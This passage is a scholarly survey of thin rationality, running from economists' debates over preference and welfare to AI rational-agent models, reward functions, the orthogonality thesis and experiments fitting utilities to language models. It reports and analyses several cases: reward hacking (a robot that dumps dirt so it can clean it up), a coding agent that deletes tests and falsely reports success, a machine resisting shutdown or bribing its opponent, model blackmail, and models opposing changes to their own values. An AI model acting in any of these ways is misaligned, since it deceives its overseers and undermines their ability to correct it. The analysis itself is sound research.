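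*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2005) defends a stricter separation against economists who wanted to use brain scans. In a passage that the blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes, Gul and Pesendorfer argue that a physiological examination cannot measure someone's aversion to risk as economists define it, because only choices can reveal it. In their view, a psychological theory is useful to economists only if it leads to new predictions about choices that they can test.

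The blog Econlib (2006) grants that findings in one field cannot contradict a field with a different subject, just as a study of cats cannot refute a theorem about prime numbers. But it complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics and psychology separate by definition. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, since parts of its theory have content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

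In *Rational Decisions* (2009), the game theorist Ken Binmore argues that utilities only record what a person chooses, so they cannot explain why she chooses it. If one of the neighbours with the shared staircase cleans even though she knows that she would gain an hour by not cleaning, Binmore would say that hours gained do not measure her utility, so she was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The theorem that rational players do not cooperate in that game then gives her no reason to stop cleaning.

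This makes the theory neutral by removing any advice it might have offered. Binmore does add a condition, named after Aesop, that a person's preferences should not depend on what is feasible. The fox who stops wanting grapes because he cannot reach them violates it. But an economist can treat the condition as a limit on her method rather than a criticism of the fox. If his preferences change with the height of the grapes, she cannot use his past choices to predict what he will do when the grapes are lower.

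### Satisfied preferences as a benefit

Economists also advise governments, and for that they need more than predictions. Suppose drivers would pay £3 million for a bypass and the people living beside it would accept £2 million to put up with the noise. A cost-benefit analyst reports a net benefit of £1 million. She has assumed that people are better off when they get what they prefer, which is a claim about what is good for them, even though she has not judged whether speed is a better end than quiet.

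Hausman rejected the claim in a 2012 book, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. He argued that satisfying a preference does not in itself make someone better off, since people have false beliefs and sometimes knowingly sacrifice their own interests. Elster's adaptive preferences raise a similar problem. But Hausman thinks economists can use preferences as evidence of welfare when those preferences are self-interested, well informed and undistorted, because people usually try to choose what is good for them and are often right. Hausman (2010) also criticises the proposal to replace preference with happiness.

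This defence of cost-benefit analysis is sensible but not neutral. An economist who treats preferences as evidence has to judge when the evidence is unreliable, which requires some idea of what is good for people. She may need to assume only that pain and early death are usually bad for people, which the drivers and the residents would probably both accept.

### The inner rational agent

Inconsistent choices make it harder to use preferences as a guide to welfare. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. The median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. Being handed a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but a requirement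 of consistency does not determine which figure is right.

Many behavioural economists respond by trying to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein discuss a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and they count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that it assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences in a faulty psychological shell.

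They test the assumption with Joe, who picks cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the cake would affect his pleasure and his health. He may still find that nothing he knows or values settles which matters more. If he then takes whichever is at the front because he feels drawn to it, he makes no error of reasoning. He could instead adopt a fixed ranking arbitrarily, but there would be no reason to attribute that ranking to Joe.

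The argument does not apply to every inconsistent choice. Infante and colleagues accept that people are probably making a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for identical gas or electricity. The price provides a standard for judging that choice, which Joe's choice between pleasure and health lacks.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the critique. He thinks we can say that Joe really prefers fruit, without imagining anyone inside him, if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets eating sweets. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues reply that Joe regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in a mirror. If he had gone to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted that instead. An economist who relies only on what Joe feels at the mirror has decided that he weighs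 health and pleasure correctly there. Hausman's evidence would be stronger if Joe gave the same answer in the cafeteria.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently. It distinguishes procedural from structural rationality and argues that an account based on structural rationality needs no inner agent. Philosophers usually understand structural rationality as how well a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasoned her way to them. This may answer the charge of bad psychology. But a student could fit either $3.12 or $7.12 into a coherent set of preferences, so coherence alone would not tell an economist which to use.

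Bernheim and Rangel avoid having to decide which of a person's conflicting choices shows what is better for her. On their criterion, roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. Suppose a student would value a mug at $3.12 when choosing between it and money, and at $7.12 when selling it. She would take $5 over the mug in the first case and keep the mug in the second, so the criterion ranks neither above the other.

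| Alternative to the mug | When choosing | When selling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Mug | Mug | Mug is better |
| $5 | Money | Mug | None |
| $10 | Money | Money | Money is better |

The criterion never overrules her choices, but it gives no answer for $5, the only disputed sum in the table. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that economists could get more answers by setting aside choices people made when they could not attend properly or process the information, but someone would then have to decide whether being handed a mug impairs a person's judgment.

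*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* helps explain the difficulty with an impossibility result. If a person's welfare does not depend on how her options are presented, and her own choices always determine what is best for her, then her choices cannot depend on presentation either. The student's choices do, so an economist must give up one of the two assumptions. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, openly limits the authority of choice. He proposes that regulators normally respect informed, unbiased choices, but says they may sometimes override even these because the ends people choose might make their lives go less well, which would require regulators to assess ends.

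### Opportunity instead of preference

Sugden gives up trying to measure how well people's preferences are satisfied. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people have an interest in more opportunities, whether or not their preferences are coherent. If the cafeteria offers both cake and fruit, Joe has more opportunity than if it offers only fruit. This is true even if he takes cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, and nobody has to discover which he really wants.

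Sugden also changes whom economists advise. Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, says he is trying to replace economists' utilitarianism with contractarianism. A contractarian economist tells people what arrangements they could all have reason to agree to, rather than advising a planner about what would be best for them. Thoma (2020) considers Sugden's critique of purification powerful, and thinks he is addressing the problem of how welfare economists can remain opposed to paternalism when people choose inconsistently.

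The cafeteria cannot decide where to put the cake by comparing opportunities in this way, since Joe can take either dish wherever it stands. Joe might also want the cafeteria to stop selling cake so that he won't be tempted. Sugden could answer that someone might open a cake-free dining room, which would give Joe a further option. But some people object to an option being available at all, as many object to the sale of votes. An economist who recommends more opportunity to them takes a side on a question of value, even though she stays neutral about what Joe chooses.

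### Norms in the axioms

Economists who keep consistency as a standard for how people ought to choose face an objection from the philosopher Jean Hampton. In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), she argued that theories of instrumental reasoning depend on norms that do not come from the agent's desires. On her view, the axioms of expected-utility theory contain norms about how to pursue the good, so they are not neutral rules for pursuing whatever one wants.

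In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but would rather toss a coin than do either. If both outcomes have a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the theory requires her to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the treat directly to either child. Under the independence axiom, she should value a lottery only for its prizes, but she also values the fairness of the draw. She could describe her daughter's getting the treat after a fair toss as a different outcome, as Maurice did with his two ways of staying at home. A critic who rejected that description would be saying that fairness is not worth caring about.

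Hampton's deeper point is about whether a norm's authority depends on a person's desires. A Humean may say that Victor has no reason to care about the children if doing so would serve none of his desires. Suppose Victor also has cyclical preferences and no wish to be consistent. If the Humean says he ought to be consistent anyway, she accepts a norm that does not depend on his desires, so she can no longer reject a norm against cruelty merely because it does not depend on them either.

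Dreier's Humean reply, in an essay on the justification of morality, is that the rule of taking the means to one's ends is special. Suppose a woman wants to catch a train, knows she must leave now, and is unmoved by this. A further desire to take the means to her ends would not help, because she would already need to follow the rule to act on that desire. So nobody can have reasons based on desires without following the rule, whereas Victor can have many such reasons without being kind. This is a good reason to treat the means-end rule differently from a rule against cruelty. It does not extend easily to independence, since the mother with the coin takes effective means to everything she wants.

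A Humean can also deny that consistency has any authority. Broome points out that "rationality requires consistency" can be read like "survival requires water", as a condition rather than a prescription. He thinks the more natural reading is like "the law requires", which reports a prescription, but a Humean can choose the weaker sense. In that sense, calling Victor's cyclical preferences irrational only classifies them. That is enough for an economist who wants to predict what he will do. But an economist who tells the mother that she is wrong to want a coin toss has to explain why she should obey the axiom.

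## How AI's rational-agent model came to leave the objective open

During the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence adopted the economist's model of rational choice and, like economists, left the preferences for someone else to supply. An engineer can build a machine that obeys the model's axioms and choose its preferences herself, whereas an economist who wants people to obey the axioms has to give them a reason.

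### From goals to utilities

In 1981 Allen Newell, a founder of AI, set out a way to predict what an intelligent system will do without knowing how it works inside. According to his principle of rationality, if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. A goal can be any state of affairs, and the principle does not rank goals.

Newell recognised that an agent's goals and knowledge often leave its behaviour undetermined. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess signals to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a rival whom he will marry. Even someone who knew everything the princess knows could not predict her signal, because her goals conflict. An economist would assume that she ranks the two outcomes. Newell thought that assuming a complete ranking of all situations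 would mean giving up on explaining actions by goals and knowledge, because the ranking already specifies every choice.

Other researchers were more willing to borrow from economists. In *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), Horvitz, Breese and Henrion surveyed how probabilities and utilities could help build programs that apply specialists' knowledge. In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992), Doyle argued that economic rationality should matter as much to the field as logic. A program guided only by logic ranks all sound inferences equally, so it may draw endless worthless conclusions. A list of goals is not enough either. A delivery robot designed to be prompt and save fuel also needs a measure of how much fuel promptness is worth, which a utility function can provide.

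Economists treat a consumer as simply having preferences, but Doyle noticed that an artificial agent's preferences may come from a designer and can differ from the designer's own. The designer may make a mistake, the program may distort what she meant, or the agent may change its preferences as it gains experience.

The designer may also be unsure what she wants. Doyle and Thomason (1999), in *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory*, describe a man, Aethelred, who tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60, partly because he is worried about his health. A good adviser will work out what this would involve, but will also be willing to challenge the goal. Decision theory in its usual form assumes that this work has already been done.

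Russell and Norvig (1995) organised *Artificial Intelligence*, which became the field's standard textbook, around the rational agent. They define an ideal rational agent as one that always does whatever it expects will maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and any knowledge its designers built in. Outside observers set the performance measure, which is the standard of success. Russell and Norvig considered asking the agent how well it had done, but some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves, as people do when they dismiss what they failed to get as sour grapes. Elster used sour grapes to argue that a theory of rationality should examine desires, while Russell and Norvig used them to argue for a standard that the agent cannot adjust.

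Russell and Norvig put no limit on what an agent's performance measure can reward. A vacuum-cleaning robot might score points for the dirt it collects in a shift, for working quietly, or for finding time to go windsurfing at the weekend. In a footnote they warn that "you often get what you ask for". If the score depends on the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever robot will bring in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up, which is rational behavior by their definition.

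### One algorithm, two opposite robots

Researchers often describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states the agent can be in
- a set of actions
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

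"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. These values satisfy

V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the states the action could lead to.

Suppose a robot lives in a corridor of three rooms. It can try to move left or right, but if it runs into the wall at either end, it stays where it is. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins in the left room and 0 for every other step, and γ is 0.9. A computer can find the value of each room by starting with zero for all of them and applying the equation repeatedly.

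| Round | Left room | Middle room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 | 0.81 |
| Limit | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |

The limits are easy to check. A robot that stays in the left room forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. A robot that starts in the middle room gets there one step later, so the value of that room is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value of the right room is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The robot should always move towards the more valuable neighbouring room, so it goes left until it reaches the left room and stays there.

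Now move the reward to the right room and run the same program.

| Reward in | Value of left, middle and right rooms | Best move in every room |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | 10, 9, 8.1 | Left |
| Right room | 8.1, 9, 10 | Right |

The two robots do opposite things, and each does them perfectly, because the equation uses R to evaluate states but has no step that evaluates R. Similarly, Ruth and Victor satisfied the axioms of expected utility equally well despite having opposite aims for the town's children, because the axioms don't evaluate aims.

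### Intelligence as success at any goal

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built this neutrality into a definition of intelligence. They looked for what existing definitions had in common, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts more than 70 that they examined. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they concluded that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

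Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

An agent π is any rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment.

E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter added this limit to avoid choosing a discount factor. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first has 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads 936 to 900. Which is better depends on how much later rewards matter. With a limit on the total, that depends on how each environment spreads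 its rewards over time.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts four times as much as one with a 12-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on success in many environments but rejects the weighting. No program can calculate K exactly, so researchers can only approximate the formula.

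In Legg and Hutter's model, the agent gets its goal only through rewards. They considered building a goal into each agent, but that would have limited the agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would have required the agent to understand language, and explanation doesn't work well even with dogs. A reward signal lets a trainer set almost any task, much as treats do in dog training.

### What a reward function can express

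The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of methods for training agents by reward, notes that the user has to define the reward function and that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what we mean by goals.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference ranking over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between them. If the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some utility function represents it. A designer can then reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, but calculating that reward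 may require remembering the whole history.

For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues show that a fifth axiom is necessary, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by a fixed discount. If one history is better than another by 10 and the discount for that step is 0.9, it must still be better by 9 after the step. With all five axioms,

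u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t is the first step and h is the history that follows it.

Some ordinary goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and should switch on the heater in exactly one of them. Switching on the second heater is right only if the first is off, so a reward that depends only on the latest step cannot capture the goal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that no such reward can express some tasks. The designer can often solve the problem by adding the relevant history, such as whether the first heater is on, to the robot's description of its situation.

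Goals with strict limits are harder to express. A taxi company might want its car to make as many trips a day as possible while averaging no more than one near miss a day.

| Plan | Expected trips | Expected near misses | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive carefully | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| Drive fast | 30 | 2 | No |
| Toss a coin: drive carefully or stay parked | 10 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Toss a coin: drive fast or stay parked | 15 | 1 | Yes |

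The company prefers careful driving to fast driving, but prefers the coin toss that includes fast driving to the one that includes careful driving. This violates independence, so no reward function represents the company's goal exactly. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that constrained objectives can violate independence and continuity.

The hypothesis also requires completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that stating a goal as a reward rules out aims that cannot be compared. A machine advising Sen's doctor would have to rank working at the war-zone hospital against staying near her parents, or treat the two as exactly equal, even if she could do neither.

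Reward functions therefore limit the structure of a goal but not its content. A designer can reverse any goal that satisfies the five axioms by changing the sign of every reward.

### Why designers wanted this, and Russell's second thoughts

Leaving the objective open lets engineers reuse their work. Russell and Norvig describe a medical diagnosis program, a refinery controller and an English tutor as agents of the same general kind, with different measures of success. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm. Its designers did not have to decide whether winning at Go is worthwhile, just as Robbins's economist did not have to approve of wine to explain the rent of vineyards.

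Russell later considered the fixed objective a mistake. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote his 2019 summary of the standard model: "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them ...". He compared designers to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The robot that scatters dirt to clean it up is an early example of the same problem.

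A defender of thin rationality can accept Russell's objection that designers cannot state their ends completely, and that a capable machine will pursue an incomplete statement too well. Russell can make this objection without claiming that any end is irrational in itself. Midas wanted food more than gold, so his wish left out most of his own preferences, and he could see the mistake by his own standards.

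### From the formalism to the orthogonality thesis

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant, roughly, the capacity for instrumental reasoning. A very intelligent machine might therefore have the sole final goal of counting grains of sand or making paperclips, like Rawls's man who counts blades of grass.

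Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. So there is no contradiction in describing a highly capable agent that has a pointless or cruel goal.

This does not mean that anyone could build such an agent. In the corridor example, the designer lists three states and assigns a number to each. A paperclip maker would need a way to recognise paperclips in its sensor data and a way to plan in a practical amount of time. Engineers might find both, but the equation for V does not show whether they can.

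Legg and Hutter's formula supports Bostrom's thesis less than it seems to, because it measures how well an agent pursues whatever goal its environment rewards, while the thesis concerns agents that keep a final goal of their own. A robot that always goes left scores well in the corridor that rewards going left and badly in the one that rewards going right. A brilliant paperclip maker that ignored every reward would also score badly in most environments.

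The possibility of such agents does not settle how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the thesis as a claim about what is theoretically possible and then using it as if it made hostile AI probable. The symmetry between left and right in the corridor is not evidence of how many customers will order each robot. Tarsney assigns agents randomly generated utility functions to represent our ignorance of their goals, so his results do not forecast the goals developers will produce.

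Tarsney gives the thesis a more modest role in the argument that AI is dangerous. It implies that making a system very capable does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare. To conclude that such systems are dangerous, we also need to know whether it is hard to give them the right goals and to check that they have them before use, and Tarsney is unsure whether it is. He is also sceptical of the common argument that we should expect capable agents to maximise expected utility because optimisation would weed out agents open to sure losses.

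### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental reasoning but deny that it supports the usual argument for catastrophe. The first premise of that argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the danger in the first premise comes from general intelligence, which includes all human abilities. Since one of these is the ability to reconsider goals, they conclude that the second premise is true only of instrumental intelligence.

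Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A program that plays superhuman Go is like the soldier. It is not a threat, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think of all this would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they find any line between these thoughts arbitrary.

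Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A paperclip maker considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would have only one standard for comparing the two goals, the number of paperclips each would produce. Keeping its present goal will usually produce more, so it would usually keep that goal after reflecting on it. It might change its goal under threat, for instance if a stronger machine promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips in return and to destroy every paperclip if it refused.

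Häggström treats the thoughts about Go similarly. The machine can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, and killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins, the claim is false, and a more intelligent machine should be less likely to believe it. If the claim is about suffering, the machine can accept it and not care.

This is a good answer to the charge that the line is arbitrary. A machine that considers bribes and power supplies is looking well beyond the moves on the board, but it is still considering means to winning. Müller and Cannon's general is also choosing a means when she withdraws, since she still wants to win the war.

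But Häggström's answer assumes the machine has a single, stable final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it then changed its goal, its goal had never simply been to make paperclips. He admits this is somewhat circular. His argument would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to act on. He doubts that all these conditions hold but doesn't rule it out.

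The reply could fail even if there are no moral truths. A woman deciding whether to leave her career rarely consults one fixed standard. She has several loosely connected concerns, some of which may change while she thinks. If an advanced AI had goals like hers, it would not have one final goal by which to judge all the others. The formal model excludes this possibility only because it gives the agent one reward function and no way to revise it.

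### Whether intelligence brings values with it

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that real intelligence cannot be separated from values as it is in the rational-agent model. Animals' knowledge and values evolved together because both helped them survive. An animal notices predators and food and ignores most of its surroundings, so its values filter for relevance. Without such filters, an agent would have too much to consider. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could be played in about 4 × 10^88 ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms.

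Heylighen thinks a machine that judged everything by one fixed utility function would face an explosion of possibilities. Language models avoid this by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and so they also absorb human values. He concludes that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using human flesh as raw material.

He is right that an intelligent agent needs to know what is relevant, but relevance depends on the goal. AlphaZero was trained to win, and it learned which positions deserve attention without examining every possible game. With the opposite reward, the same method could presumably learn which positions help a player lose. A skilled poisoner also notices what matters for his purpose and ignores the rest. So the argument shows that intelligence requires some values, in the broad sense of standards for choosing what to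 consider, but not that those values must be good.

Heylighen's claim about language models does not depend on this general argument. If models learn skill and decency from the same texts, the two might tend to go together, even though a model could in principle have one without the other. But Heylighen also says that developers must train these models to refuse to help people make bombs or write blackmail notes, and that a model might resort to blackmail to save its user's job. Developers would hardly need such safeguards if knowledge learned from human texts always came with the values to use it well.

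Edward Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, takes nearly the opposite view. He distinguishes intelligence, which means optimising for a given goal, from wisdom, which means questioning whether anyone should pursue that goal at all. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would also be wise. Chang replies partly by citing the orthogonality thesis, but this will not persuade people who make the objection, because they already reject the thesis. His observation that language models kept flattering their users as they became much more capable is better evidence, though it covers only the systems built so far.

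In Chang's main example, the owner of a software project tells a coding agent to clean it up. The agent deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang calls the agent intelligent but unwise. The owner presumably wanted working software, though, so deleting the tests was a poor means to her end even by the standards of the thin theory. The example supports his distinction between intelligence and wisdom only if the agent understood what she wanted and followed the literal instruction anyway.

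## What trained language models show, and proposals for richer models of value

Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it until people approve of its answers, without writing down a utility function for it. Only experiments can show whether the trained model has consistent preferences and what they are. Researchers have run many since 2025, mostly by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checking whether a utility function fits the answers.

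### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and had them answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models pick one letter more often regardless of which outcome it labels.

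They then assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies randomly around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. Mazeika and colleagues estimated these numbers from some of a model's choices and used them to predict the others.

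The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, and preference cycles were rarer. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. More capable models also came closer to valuing lotteries at their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

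Some of the preferences alarmed the researchers. To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of outcomes involving N lives. Suppose a is 1 for two countries, while b is 0 for the first and 2.3 for the second. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten lives in the first country have about the same utility as one in the second. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more opposed to future changes in their own values, but less inclined to favour coercive power.

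### Rewording the questions

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and labels, and inserted the questions into long programming tasks. The rankings produced by the two models they tested, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, hardly changed.

Allowing a neutral answer made much more difference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries when it had to lean one way, but always answered "no preference" when it could. They concluded that the forced choices had largely created the ranking. But GPT-4o might have learned to give the egalitarian answer whenever it is available. A better test would keep the neutral option and vary the numbers, since a model that values lives equally should save ten Americans rather than one Japanese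 person. Still, GPT-4o's ranking of countries would not count as a considered preference on Gauthier's test, which requires people's choices to agree with what they say.

Researchers have since repeated the basic finding on newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and used them to predict 94.4% of the remaining choices on average. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a study of 56 models by Ren and colleagues, who also found that larger models had more coherent preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments and found almost no violations of transitivity. However, moving an investment to a different place in the list, or adding a clearly worse one, could change how strongly a model preferred one option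 to another.

Models' preferences look less consistent under more demanding tests. Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from least to most attractive, and had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives. On average, a model passed in only 59.5% of these series of comparisons, meaning that its tendency to choose the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. The models could identify the better versions, picking the better one 97.3% of the time when they compared two directly.

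The 59.5% figure makes the models look more erratic than they are. A series has six steps, and one small dip fails all of it, so a model that got each step right 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 61% of series. More tellingly, coherence did not simply rise with size. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored lower than its "mini" version, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning helped every version of GPT-5.4 but made another model, GLM-4.5, less consistent.

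Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, without letting them reason first. Reversing the order of the two options changed a model's ranking of moral principles, or whether it had one at all, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set of questions, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation in Grok's ranking to the second least bad. When the researchers averaged all of a model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have orderly and very similar rankings, but these matched none of the rankings from individual sets of questions.

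This is a problem for Mazeika and colleagues, who also average over both orders. They do so because a model that has no preference but must answer may always say "A", and averaging turns this habit into an even split, as expected of an indifferent chooser. They found that utility functions fit much better after averaging. But averaging can also hide the fact that a model really does rank options differently depending on which comes first. We can call such a model inconsistent only if we assume that the order of the options is not worth caring about. Broome argued that tests of consistency always depend on some assumption of this kind, though this one is easy to accept.

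Chawla, Thompson and Young suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose it acts a third of the time on each of these:

- A ≻ B ≻ C
- B ≻ C ≻ A
- C ≻ A ≻ B

Suppose a language model makes each choice using one of three rankings, ABC, BCA or CAB, picked at random with equal probability. It will choose A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. Its overall preferences form a cycle, although each ranking is transitive. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested seven models whose weights are public and found cycles that no single ranking with random errors could explain. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. The paper suggests that models may absorb rival outlooks from the millions of people whose writing they learn from. But explaining some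 models' answers about which of two cities had more people also took several rankings. That question has a right answer, so the extra rankings there probably reflect different ways of getting it wrong.

The thin theory also requires a person's actions to fit her preferences, and language models resemble the theory's rational agent least in this respect. Zhou and Ackerman set their models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if their work was judged the best. Other models, which did not know about the offers, preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, since what they wrote after appeals to try harder won 76.8% of comparisons. The result shows that we cannot assume a model will pursue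 whatever it ranks highly. It does not prove that the rankings are meaningless, because a conscientious translator might also work equally hard whoever benefits.

### Coherent preferences that nobody chose

If we treat GPT-4o's forced choices as preferences, they illustrate how little consistency constrains ends. Presumably nobody at OpenAI chose a ranking that values people differently by nationality, but such a ranking can be just as transitive as one that values them equally.

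Retraining gives more direct evidence, because it can change what a model prefers without making its choices much less orderly. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of open questions on which the model named its own highest-ranked option fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to several levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched each level.

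These results are compatible with the orthogonality thesis but much weaker than it, since they concern a few systems that all learned from human writing. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable, probably because they learn from much the same text. So capability and ends may be independent in principle but still be correlated in the systems people build.

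The results also do not show that ends are beyond criticism. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may answer, when asked directly, that it does not favour any country's people. A defender of the thin theory can object to the conflict between this answer and its choices. She would have no such objection if the model openly and consistently ranked Japanese lives above American ones. A critic would then have to say that the ranking itself is wrong.

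### The case against preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises researchers who treat human values as preferences for an AI system to satisfy. It makes three main objections to expected-utility theory as a standard for people and machines.

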